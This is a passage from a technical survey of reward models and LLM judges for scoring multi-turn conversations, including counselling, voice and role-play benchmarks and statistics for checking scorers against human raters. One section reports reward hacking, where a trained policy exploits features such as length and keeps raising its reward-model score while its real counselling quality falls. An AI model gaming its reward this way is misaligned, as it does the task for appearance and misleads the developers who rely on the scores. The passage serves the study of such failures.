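Wang and colleagues trained two separate models on the same data, one for the steps and one for the reply, to see whether judging both in one sequence helped.

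| Measure, % | Separate models | UnifiReward | UnifiReward with rewritten dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses of the conversation detected | 54.7 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| Wrong inferences about emotion detected | 20.3 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| Wrong strategies detected | 21.4 | 25.2 | 42.9 |
| Verdicts on replies that match the annotators' | 51.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |

Combining the judgments helped a little, but changing the training data helped more. For the last column, GPT-4o rewrote dialogues to suit speakers with different personalities. When it rewrote them without specifying personalities, detection of wrong analyses fell from 55.5 to 30.3 per cent, probably because the dialogues all took on GPT-4o's style. Even the best version missed seven in ten wrong inferences about emotion, so a "True" from UnifiReward on that step is weak evidence that the inference is right.

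Training the policy with UnifiReward took 8.8 per cent longer per round than with the two separate models. Wang and colleagues didn't compare UnifiReward's speed with that of a model that returns only a number.

The measured gain from training with UnifiReward depends heavily on which model is the baseline. On ESC-Eval, where LLM judges rate simulated support conversations, the original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2. Fine-tuning on example dialogues lowered the score to 74.0, and reinforcement learning with UnifiReward then raised it to 86.6. On SAGE, which tracks a simulated user's emotional state, the corresponding scores were 72.5, 26.0 and 73.5. Much of the apparent gain from UnifiReward therefore only recovered what fine-tuning had lost.

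The policy also became repetitive, so Wang and colleagues divided its reward by a measure of repetition:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r}{(1 + \tau s_{\text{history}})(1 + \tau s_{\text{group}})}$$

The two *s* terms measure the output's average similarity to earlier messages and to other outputs for the same input. τ is close to 0 for short outputs and close to 1 for long ones. If τ is 1 and both similarities are 0.5, a reward of 3 falls to 1.33. With this repetition penalty, the policy scored 88.9 on ESC-Eval and 85.1 on SAGE, so nearly all of its improvement over the original model on SAGE came from the penalty.

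Voice assistants also have to choose when to speak. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores spoken conversations in which both sides can talk at once. The model receives a recording with each speaker on a separate track. It writes one analysis of whether the assistant's words fit the conversation and another of whether the assistant spoke at the right time, then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. Timing faults include interrupting a user who has only paused and falling silent when the user murmurs agreement. Content faults include what Chen and colleagues call "interruption amnesia", in which the assistant loses track of the conversation after an interruption. This is closer to the failure in the neighbour's note.

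Chen and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model in three stages. It first learned to transcribe both speakers and mark when each one spoke. It then learned to imitate 2,670 evaluations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from transcripts and timestamps. Finally, it generated several evaluations of each conversation, and reinforcement learning rewarded those with the right format and score.

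That last reward doesn't check the analyses, so the model could reach the right score for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare its analyses of 40 excerpts with explanations written in advance. The experts rated the agreement between the two at 4.13 out of 5, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.95.

The scores matched human labels for 98.5 per cent of synthetic conversations like those in the training data, but for only 77.3 per cent of real conversations between people and voice assistants, where GPT-4o reached 68.2 per cent. Those last two figures are consistent with a test set of 44 conversations, which would make the difference only four conversations. On real conversations between two people, GPT-4o was more accurate, at 92.5 per cent against 86.8. The training data included only 389 real recordings alongside more than 6,000 synthetic ones, but without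 the real recordings, accuracy on conversations with voice assistants fell to 56.8 per cent.

A score of 0 or 1 works for users who dislike a conversation if either its content or its timing is bad. But a good answer that comes slightly late gets the same score as nonsense, which gives a policy little guidance. Chen and colleagues suggest scoring content and timing separately, but they haven't yet used their model to train a policy. A developer of a text assistant could similarly ask for separate analyses of how well the latest reply answers the user and whether it is consistent with earlier replies.

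### One model trained on several judges

A panel of LLM judges can correct for some of its members' individual biases, but scoring each conversation takes several expensive calls. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the panel only to label training data. It trains a scorer, MTDEval, on these labels, and MTDEval then scores conversations without the panel.

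Tang and colleagues started from 831,000 Chinese conversations, kept coherent ones of 2 to 10 turns, and translated them into English. Several LLMs wrote alternative replies of different quality but nearly equal length. Five judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared the two versions of each conversation on ten qualities and overall, answering "A", "B" or "Fair" for a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept a pair only if all five judges gave consistent answers, which left about 11,000 pairs.

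MTDEval reads each conversation with Llama-3-8B, which already had training as a reward model. These weights stay fixed, and only a small network that turns the model's representation of the conversation into a score *f* learns from the new labels. The probability that conversation B is better than A is:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{f(B) - f(A)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used here in place of the Bradley-Terry model's logistic function. The constant σ represents the uncertainty in each conversation's quality and starts at 1. With σ at 1, *P* is 0.76 if B scores one point more than A.

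The method also estimates how reliable each judge is. For judge *j*, αⱼ is the probability of choosing B when B really is better, and βⱼ the probability of choosing A when A is. Let *r*ⱼ be 1 if the judge chose B and 0 if it chose A. The probability of all the judges' choices for a pair is then:

$$L = P\prod_j \alpha_j^{r_j}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-r_j} + (1-P)\prod_j \beta_j^{1-r_j}(1-\beta_j)^{r_j}$$

The first term covers the case where B is better, and the second covers the case where A is better. Training adjusts the scoring network and the reliabilities together to maximize *L* over all pairs. The formula doesn't include ties.

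Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and chooses B, while two others are right 60 per cent of the time and choose A. If B is better, the probability of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If A is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The choices are four times as likely if B is better, so training raises B's score relative to A's, even though A won the vote.

The method estimates each judge's reliability from the judges' labels and the scores fitted to them, without human labels. If all five judges overrate polished prose, the method will too. The formula also has a second solution that fits the labels equally well, with all the scores reversed and every judge usually wrong. Tang and colleagues start every reliability at 0.5, halfway between the two solutions. Their results show that training reached the correct one, but starting at 0.7, for example, would make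 the reversed one less likely.

The training conversations may also teach MTDEval little about consistency. In the published example, a user asks for a poem about summer, then for outdoor activities, then for healthy foods. Both assistants receive the same messages, and each request makes sense without the previous ones. Tang and colleagues selected conversations that the user steers without the assistant's influence. If most pairs resemble the example, a judge could compare the two conversations reply by reply without having to notice a contradiction like the one in the neighbour's note.

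Tang and colleagues created Daily-MTD, a set of everyday conversations, to test MTDEval against human judgment. Ten computer science students held 1,080 conversations of 2 to 10 turns with two chatbots, and five language-technology researchers selected 600 and rated them from 1 to 10. Tang and colleagues also drew 300 pairs from the same material. Some conversations are easy to judge, such as one in which a user asks how to avoid computer viruses and the assistant suggests making sure the computer is running and checking the lights.

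The two correlations in the table below compare each evaluator's scores with the researchers' ratings. Pearson's measures how close the relationship between scores and ratings is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. ArmoRM is the reward model that MTDEval's fixed weights come from.

| Evaluator | Daily-MTD, Pearson | Daily-MTD, Spearman | Daily-MTD pairs with ties, % | Daily-MTD pairs without ties, % | Chatbot Arena with ties, % |
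|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 0.440 | 64.9 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Grok-3 | 0.687 | 0.448 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 69.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 | 0.460 | 66.3 | 79.7 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.669 | 0.396 | 68.0 | 80.7 | 70.2 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 0.589 | 0.373 | 61.3 | 76.4 | 57.8 |
| MTDEval, 8B | 0.662 | 0.523 | 65.3 | 81.9 | 71.2 |

MTDEval roughly matches four of the judges it was trained on, but it leads DeepSeek-R1 by fewer than four pairs on the Daily-MTD pairs without ties. It did worse than the judges at rating single conversations from MT-Bench, with a Pearson correlation of 0.587, compared with 0.630 to 0.708 for the judges. Training on all five judges worked better than training on any one of them, but Tang and colleagues made no other comparison, so a plain majority vote might have done as well as the estimated reliabilities.

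MTDEval took 0.10 seconds to rate a conversation on two consumer graphics cards, while Prometheus-2-7B, an open evaluator that writes its assessments, took 1.36 seconds. At those speeds, scoring the 102,400 rollouts of the training run described earlier would take 2.8 hours with MTDEval and 39 hours with Prometheus-2-7B. Tang and colleagues attribute MTDEval's speed to returning a score without generating text, but that doesn't explain why ArmoRM, which has the same underlying model and also returns scores, took 0.75 seconds. They timed only open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so exactly how much time MTDEval would save over the five judges is unknown.

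### Adding analysis to an existing judge

A developer without training data can instead give an LLM judge more specific instructions. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) uses two ideas from linguistics to help a judge choose between two candidates for the last reply in a long conversation.

One prompt has the judge label the dialogue acts in each message, meaning what the speaker is doing by sending it. In "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?", the user gives positive feedback, thanks the assistant and asks a question. In the conversations that Ramnath and colleagues examined, users changed their dialogue acts from one message to the next about 73 per cent of the time. The labels are meant to help the judge notice when a reply is still answering an earlier kind of request.

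The other prompt uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A later extension for AI systems brings the total to twelve. The judge decides which reply satisfies each maxim better, then chooses one of the replies.

LLM judges tend to favour the reply they see first, so Amulet runs each prompt twice, with the replies in opposite orders. If the two votes based on dialogue acts agree, Amulet accepts that choice. If they disagree, it uses votes based on the maxims. If those also disagree, it uses either an ordinary judge that explains its choice or a reward model.

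The fern conversation shows why the second prompt may be necessary. The correct and faulty notes both contain instructions for the neighbour on watering the plant, so their dialogue acts are the same. Only the maxims, especially truthfulness, could distinguish the correct notes from the faulty ones.

Ramnath and colleagues tested the method on existing preference pairs with at least four user messages, using GPT-4o as the judge. INF-ORM is a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

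| Method | Anthropic test set, % | WildFeedback, % | Nectar, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with explanation | 55.9 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Dialogue acts only | 59.8 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| Maxims only | 49.8 | 62.2 | 69.9 |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims | 62.6 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims, then explanation | 64.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| INF-ORM | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.7 |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims, then INF-ORM | 67.0 | 84.2 | 83.1 |

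The full sequence gained 5 to 8 percentage points over GPT-4o with an explanation. But the test counts a disagreement between the two votes as an error, so any extra step that settles disagreements can only raise the accuracy, even if it settles them at random. On the Anthropic test set, dialogue acts gave 59.8 per cent correct choices, 24.3 per cent wrong choices and 15.9 per cent disagreements. The full sequence gave 64.1 per cent correct choices, 30.9 per cent wrong choices and 5.0 per cent disagreements. It therefore settled a further 10.9 per cent of cases, 4.3 correctly and 6.6 wrongly, which is worse than chance.

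If coin flips settled the remaining disagreements, dialogue acts alone would score 67.8 per cent on that test and the full sequence 66.6. The full sequence would still lead by about two points on WildFeedback and about one on Nectar. Ramnath and colleagues report disagreement rates only for their own methods, so the ordinary judge's scores can't be corrected in the same way.

Adding Amulet to INF-ORM raised accuracy by more than five points on Nectar, made no real difference on WildFeedback and lowered it slightly on the Anthropic test. A developer with a strong reward model should therefore try Amulet on their own conversations before paying for it. A pair from the Anthropic test takes an average of 2.5 calls if the later prompts run only when needed. Each call based on dialogue acts also labels the whole conversation, so it costs more as the conversation grows.

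All the pairs differ only in the last reply. Ramnath and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit highly specialised conversations, such as those entirely about debugging code. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer judges may gain less from such instructions.

### Is a preference model needed at all?

The first three designs learn from preferences or other judgments, but developers increasingly train language models without such scorers. For maths and code, the standard reward now comes from a program that checks the answer or runs tests. For tasks without a checkable answer, an LLM judge can apply a rubric. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe both trends in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* but defend preference models for open-ended tasks.

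Checkable outcomes allow much longer training because the policy has fewer ways to raise its reward without doing the task. With a preference model, the policy can exploit any feature that happens to raise the model's score, such as length. A rubric still relies on an LLM's judgment, but anyone can read its criteria and dispute them. A developer has to test a preference model to find out whether it undervalues something like consistency.

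Baldo and colleagues reply that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a preference model can learn qualities that people recognise but find hard to describe. They also cite the study by Jafari and colleagues, in which psychiatrists agreed poorly despite sharing a rubric, as evidence that even experts find it hard to set good criteria.

This defence is limited because a preference model trained on pairs without contradictions has the same gap as a rubric that doesn't mention them, and the gap is harder to see in the model. Disagreements like the psychiatrists' could also affect preference labels.

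Baldo and colleagues' experiments show that a preference model is useful but risky to rely on alone. They trained a clinical counselling assistant with a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. The assistant's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward model's scores kept rising. In a second run, they subtracted half a point for each undesirable behaviour that a judge found in a reply, using a list that another LLM expanded during training. The assistant then finished at 3.80 on MindEval. Written criteria made the preference model more useful, but the main experiment doesn't show whether a good rubric alone would have done better.

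Checkable outcomes are best suited to conversations with a definite result, such as changing a booking or fixing a program. A developer who cares about the user's time also has to count turns or wrong answers along the way. Rubrics are better when the requirements are known in advance or appear in the conversation, as with safety rules and instructions the user gives in the first turn. Preference models are better for creative writing and emotional support, where tone and timing matter and a list of requirements would leave out much of what people value.

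Many products need more than one of these methods. For spoken conversation, *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single generative reward model that applies a rubric where criteria exist and otherwise compares the reply with a reference. A developer can also apply all three methods to one reply. For the neighbour's note, a program can count the sentences, an LLM can check the watering advice against the first turn, and a preference model can judge whether the note is friendly. If the developer adds up the results, a high score for friendliness could make up for advice that kills the plant. It would be safer to count the preference score only if the note passes both checks.

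## Checking the scorer against human judgment

A scorer returns a number for any conversation, so its developer has to find out whether the numbers match what people think. The researchers behind *MUSIC* skipped this check, which takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the conversations that the scorer will have to judge, and keep them out of its training data. The wrong sample can make a scorer look much better than it is, as synthetic conversations did for the voice scorer in the previous section.
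2. Have two or three people label every conversation independently, with the same instructions as the scorer and without seeing its verdicts.
3. Measure how well these people agree with one another.
4. Measure the scorer's agreement with them in the same way.

The scorer's agreement with people (the fourth result) means little without people's agreement with each other (the third). A scorer that agrees with people on 70 per cent of pairs does about as well as another person would if people also agree with each other on 70 per cent, but it is poor if they agree on 95 per cent. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test for social bias in multi-turn conversations, reports both figures. Three people marked replies as biased or unbiased under the LLM judge's own guidelines. Agreement was moderate both among the three and between their majority vote and the judge. Using the majority vote slightly favours the judge,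 because it removes some individual errors. Comparing the judge with one rater at a time would be fairer.

People can also agree on the wrong answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) objects to treating human labels as a gold standard, partly because annotators tend to overlook misinformation. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) compare both human raters and LLM judges with a separately audited set of labels. They point out that raters who pass almost every conversation agree almost perfectly, and that when some of them start to notice faults, agreement falls even though the labels become more accurate.

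A developer who audits the conversations where the raters and the scorer disagree should also audit a random sample of those where they agree. Auditing only the disagreements would save money, but it would miss the mistakes that both make, such as overlooking the contradiction in the neighbour's note.

### What the measures mean

The usual measure for preference pairs is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the chosen reply the higher score. Random guessing gets half of them right. Best-of-N accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of cases in which the scorer ranks the one good reply above all the flawed ones. With four flawed replies, guessing succeeds a fifth of the time.

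Labels such as "contradicts itself" need a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected if both sides used each label as often as they do now, but at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose people find contradictions in 10 of 100 conversations. The scorer also flags 10, including six that people flagged. The two agree on 92 conversations, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.56. A scorer that never flagged anything would still agree with people on 90 conversations, but its kappa would be 0.

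Kappa depends on how common the fault is. If half the conversations contained a contradiction and the scorer flagged half, 92 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. *DyMT-ESB* therefore uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays higher when one label is rare. The first scorer in the example gets an AC1 of 0.90. But the scorer that never flags anything gets 0.89, so AC1 alone can't show whether a scorer detects rare faults.

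Luo and Gao prefer the net detection rate, which is the share of faulty conversations the scorer flags minus the share of sound ones it flags. The first scorer flags six of ten faulty conversations and four of 90 sound ones, for a rate of 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. The scorer that flags nothing gets 0. Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't change just because faults become more or less common.

To check whether a scorer puts several models in the right order, developers use Spearman's rank correlation:

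$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, one from the scorer and one from people. The result is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### How precise a small check is

With *n* independent pairs and a measured accuracy of *p*, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately:

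$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a scorer agrees with people on 80 per cent of 200 pairs, the margin of error is 5.5 points, so its true rate of agreement probably lies between 74.5 and 85.5 per cent. The 500 human comparisons suggested earlier would reduce the margin to 3.5 points. Halving it to about 2.8 points would take 800 pairs.

Small differences between two scorers are hard to confirm. Suppose one scorer gets 80 per cent of the 200 pairs right and another gets 84. If there are 30 pairs that only one of the two gets right, the second scorer is right on 19 of them and the first on 11. Two equally accurate scorers would split 30 such pairs at least that unevenly about one time in five.

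Measuring how well the scorer detects rare faults takes even more data. In the plant example, the detection rate of 60 per cent comes from only ten faulty conversations and has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The developer can add conversations with known faults to measure detection more precisely, but then has to estimate how common faults are from the original random sample.

### A test on six sessions of counselling

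Counselling is hard to score because a reply can sound kind and still harm the client. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scorers on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which clients learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. The 118 cases, each with six sessions, came from the American Psychological Association's website, CBT textbooks and DiaCBT, a set of synthetic cases.

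They made 13,893 test items from these cases. Each item gives the scorer a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far and the latest messages. The scorer never reads the six full sessions, so it relies on an LLM's summaries for the earlier content. Any fact that a summary leaves out is lost to the scorer, as happens when a program cuts a long conversation to fit a model's input limit.

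The good reply in each item is what the counsellor said in the source case. Zhou and colleagues prompted ten LLMs to write the flawed replies as subtle versions of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients report, such as a therapist who doesn't listen or a loss of hope. The researchers removed replies that were off-topic, unsafe, repetitive or very different in length from the counsellor's, along with pairs in which the flawed reply was obviously poor. About half the items are a choice between the good reply and one flawed reply, and the rest have four flawed replies.

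Three licensed CBT practitioners independently chose the better reply in 200 of the pairs. They picked the intended reply in 86, 92 and 94 per cent of cases. All three agreed on 84 per cent of pairs, and the majority choice matched the intended label on 96 per cent. That is higher than the 73 per cent Chang and colleagues found for their unfiltered customer-service pairs.

The table shows eight of the 16 scorers. The last column gives the best-of-five accuracy expected from the pairwise accuracy if the four comparisons were independent.

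| Scorer | Type | Pairwise accuracy, % | Best-of-five accuracy, % | Expected if independent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86.5 | 67.0 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78.0 | 73.4 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 83.7 | 62.7 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 83.7 | 60.9 | 49.0 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward model | 81.2 | 57.6 | 43.5 |
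| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LLM judge | 78.6 | 55.8 | 38.2 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | Reward model | 70.5 | 39.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65.1 | 40.0 | 18.0 |

Most of the drop between the two tests follows from arithmetic, though Zhou and colleagues read it as a sign that scorers struggle when several subtly flawed replies compete with the good one. A scorer that wins each comparison with a probability of 0.865 would win all four with a probability of 0.865⁴, or 56 per cent, if the comparisons were independent. The top reward model and every other scorer in the table did better than this calculation predicts, probably because their mistakes cluster in the same difficult cases. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a developer who plans to choose among several candidates, because that test requires the same kind of choice.

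The practitioners never took the best-of-five test, so nobody knows how far the top model's 67 per cent is below what they would score. They averaged 90.7 per cent on pairs, and at that rate they would get four comparisons in a row right 68 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes clustered, so they would probably do better than that.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did unusually well on best-of-five. LLM judges see all five replies together and pick one, which may have helped it notice the reply that was different. A reward model scores each reply separately. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4o-mini were also among the ten models that wrote the flawed replies. If they favor their own writing, the test underrates them.

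### Slow harms and longer prompts

The scorers were better at detecting a therapist's bad behaviour than its effects on the client. Six of the leading scorers averaged 85.8 per cent pairwise accuracy on misbehaviour, such as judging or devaluing the client, and 79.4 per cent on negative effects of treatment. Replies meant to reflect growing problems, a loss of hope or unpleasant feelings during therapy were among the hardest to score, and even these scorers' best-of-five accuracy on them was often below 65 per cent.

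Zhou and colleagues conclude that scorers miss harm that builds up over time. Their items support a narrower conclusion, because each contains a single flawed reply rather than a series of slightly harmful ones. Accuracy also didn't decline steadily over the six sessions. The top reward model's average over the two tests rose from 75.8 per cent in early sessions to 81.2 per cent in late ones, although most of the six models did worse on best-of-five in the third to fifth sessions. The summaries may have kept the growing history from lowering the models' accuracy.

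Developers often try to improve an LLM judge with a longer prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried four common methods on three judges: adding two worked examples, supplying retrieved reference material about CBT, asking the judge to revise its first verdict, and asking it to reason step by step. The table shows best-of-five accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
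| Plain | 62.7 | 55.8 | 40.0 |
| Two examples | 60.0 | 53.8 | 38.7 |
| CBT reference material | 65.8 | 60.3 | 48.1 |
| Revising the verdict | 62.9 | 54.8 | 20.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.8 | 50.5 | 25.4 |

Only the reference material helped all three models. Revision left the smallest model no better than guessing, perhaps because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. These models are small, and newer ones trained to reason may benefit from working step by step. Still, the result gives developers a reason to test a longer prompt against human labels before paying for the extra text.

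### Whether PRMB measures counselling quality

The benchmark has a design flaw. Every good reply comes from a source case and every flawed one from an LLM given special instructions, so a scorer could do well by recognising the style of textbook counselling. The length filter removes only one such clue. The bias could also work the other way, since the benchmark would underrate a scorer's ability to judge therapy if the scorer favoured the polished style of LLMs. To settle this, the same LLMs could write replies without planted faults for the scorer to compare with the source replies. If the scorer still preferred the source replies about as often as before, it would be judging style.

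Zhou and colleagues also tested whether PRMB predicts how useful a scorer is in practice. Four language models each wrote 16 replies to new counselling prompts, and each scorer selected the reply it rated highest. The researchers measured the quality of the selected replies with BERTScore, which estimated how similar they were to replies from a CBT counsellor. The scorers' ranking on PRMB had a rank correlation of 0.700 with their ranking on this test, compared with 0.633 for the general benchmark RewardBench 2.

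The reported significance levels are consistent with a comparison of nine scorers. With nine scorers, ρ is 0.700 when the squared rank differences add up to 36 and 0.633 when they add up to 44, so a few changes in rank could erase PRMB's advantage. Text similarity is also a weak measure of good counselling, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a note telling the neighbour to let the soil dry out shares most of its words with one telling them to keep it moist.

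A scorer that does well on counselling conversations may not do well on other kinds. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests scorers on role play, in which the assistant speaks as a character such as Harry Potter. It uses pairs of conversations that are identical except for the last reply. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language technology compared the replies, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

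| Scorer | Average, % | Role consistency, % | Multi-turn coherence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 88.3 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70.6 | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM | 58.5 | 50.7 | 61.9 |

The top reward model on PRMB falls to 65.1 per cent here, and on role consistency it does only a little better than guessing. Judging from the percentages, that skill probably has about 70 pairs, which would give a margin of error of 11 points. INF-ORM, which did well in the experiments with Amulet, does no better than guessing there.

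Ding and colleagues trained their own reward model, RoleRM, on human rankings of role-play replies. The rankings used criteria similar to the benchmark's, and some of the conversations came from the same collections, though the examples were different. RoleRM's large lead shows that training data resembling the test helps, but some of that lead may come from learning these researchers' particular standards. Even so, RoleRM is weakest on consistency and coherence.

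### Does agreement fall as the question gets broader?

Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80 per cent of the time on MT-Bench. For an evenly balanced choice between two replies, 80 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of just 0.6. Newer evaluations use longer conversations and report how agreement varies with the question.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) used very narrow questions to grade replies. People held 452 spoken conversations of three to eight turns with an assistant and stopped when it made a mistake that depended on the conversation history. They then wrote yes/no criteria for the last reply in each conversation, 1,712 in total. One criterion, for a user who had ruled out leather, was "Avoids mentioning leather products". Six LLM judges applied these criteria to replies that people had also graded.

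*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) asked broader questions. It tested assistants that use online services to answer three related requests in a row, the first deliberately vague. One LLM judge decided whether each request was fully met, and another rated the whole conversation on five qualities, including consistency, relevance and efficiency.

In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) had coding assistants ask a simulated user for the details of a software problem and then fix it. An LLM judge rated each conversation from 1 to 3 for naturalness (how easy the assistant was to understand and talk to) and for coherence (whether its messages followed logically and led towards a solution). People also rated 360 of these conversations.

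| Question | Source | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the last reply meet this written criterion? | Gosai and colleagues | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Does this message ask the user for information? | King and Flanigan | 0.87 |
| Did the assistant fully meet this request? | Gholami and colleagues | 0.68 |
| Was the assistant natural to talk to? | King and Flanigan | 0.70 (weighted) |
| How good was the conversation on five qualities? | Gholami and colleagues | 0.53 (weighted) |
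| Was the whole conversation coherent? | King and Flanigan | 0.51 (weighted) |

Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the version used here, a two-point difference on the scale counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

Agreement falls as the questions get broader. Comparisons between studies are loose because the studies used different judges, scales and conversations, and some of the gap may reflect disagreement among the human raters. Comparisons within each study are more persuasive. King and Flanigan's three figures come from the same kind of conversation, although a different model answered the question about single messages. Naturalness and coherence both concern the whole conversation, so breadth alone doesn't explain why agreement differs between them. To rate coherence, a judge has to check that each message follows from the last and that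 the whole conversation leads to the user's goal.

The narrow criteria take work to write, which is easy to overlook. Whoever wrote the one about leather had already found the message that mattered and worked out what it required of the last reply, so the judge only had to check the result. For the fern conversation, a person could write "The note tells the neighbour to keep the soil moist", and almost any judge could apply it, even without reading the first turn. But that criterion works only for replies to that conversation. A developer with a fixed set of test conversations can reuse such criteria for every new model, while conversations that branch after the first reply need new ones.

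Small errors also add up when a reply has to meet every criterion. Gosai and colleagues report 93 per cent agreement with people, and each conversation has 3.8 criteria on average. If errors were independent, the judge would get every criterion in a conversation right about 76 per cent of the time. The final pass or fail would be correct somewhat more often, because a mistaken "yes" doesn't matter if the reply fails another criterion.

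High agreement also doesn't prove that the question was good. A scorer that only checks whether the neighbour's note has two sentences would agree almost perfectly with people answering the same question, but it would not detect the advice that would kill the plant.

Average agreement with human raters across all turns can hide a fault in the scorer that appears only in later ones. In ToolTurns, the judge of task success receives the search results and other evidence for the current request but not for earlier ones. It may therefore reject a correct answer that relies on something the assistant found two turns earlier. All nine assistants scored lower on both follow-up requests than on the first, and Gholami and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this decline comes from the missing evidence. Measuring the judge's agreement with human raters separately for each of the three requests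 would help show how much.

### Good rankings from poor individual judgments

King and Flanigan's coherence judge agreed only moderately with people, yet it usually ranked systems correctly. They compared 12 systems, or 66 pairs. Human ratings for coherence differed significantly in 51 pairs, and the judge chose the better system in 43 of them (84.3 per cent). Ratings for naturalness differed significantly in 42 pairs, and it chose the better system in all of them.

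This is possible because random errors partly cancel out over many conversations, and a bias that affects every system equally leaves their order unchanged. Luo and Gao give a formula for the effect. If the scorer's error rates are the same for both systems, the difference it measures is, on average:

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{net detection rate} \times \text{true difference}$$

The scorer from the plant example has a net detection rate of 0.56. If one model contradicts itself in 20 per cent of conversations and another in 10 per cent, the scorer will flag about 15.6 per cent of the first model's conversations and 10 per cent of the second's. It ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 5.6. However, four in ten of the second model's flagged conversations contain no contradiction, and the scorer misses four in ten of that model's conversations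 that do contain one.

A poor scorer therefore needs more conversations to reach the same ranking. A perfect scorer would need about 96 conversations from each model to rank these two correctly 97.5 per cent of the time, and this scorer needs about 275. Scoring extra conversations automatically costs little, so it may be worthwhile for a developer who only wants to know which model is better. The extra conversations don't help someone who has to decide whether a particular reply is safe to send.

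Averaging fails when the scorer's errors differ between systems. If one model writes confidently and the scorer misses contradictions in confident prose, scoring more conversations will make the developer surer of the wrong ranking. The 84.3 per cent figure also excludes the 15 pairs that people could not clearly separate. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's will often face a pair that close.

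Rankings can also change with the measure used. In ToolTurns, the rankings of the nine assistants by conversation quality and by task success had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality and eighth for success because it made few calls to online services and wrote fluent answers that often didn't resolve the request. Without that model, the correlation would be 0.64, so a correlation across nine systems can depend heavily on one of them. The developer has to decide which measure matters before choosing human labels to test the scorer against.

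### Correcting a scorer with human labels

Human ratings can also improve a scorer. *MELISSA*, a method for evaluating long conversations, divides each conversation into smaller parts and has an LLM judge rate them. It then learns from human ratings how to correct the judge's biases, so the judge needs no further training. On 100 technical interviews conducted by AI and rated by experts, the correction alone reduced the judge's error by more than half.

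Suppose experts rate three fern conversations 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the judge gives them 8, 8.5 and 9. The judge ranks the conversations correctly, but its scores are too high and too close together. Multiplying them by 4 and subtracting 28 reproduces the experts' ratings. *MELISSA* attributes most of the judge's error to this kind of scaling problem rather than to an inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

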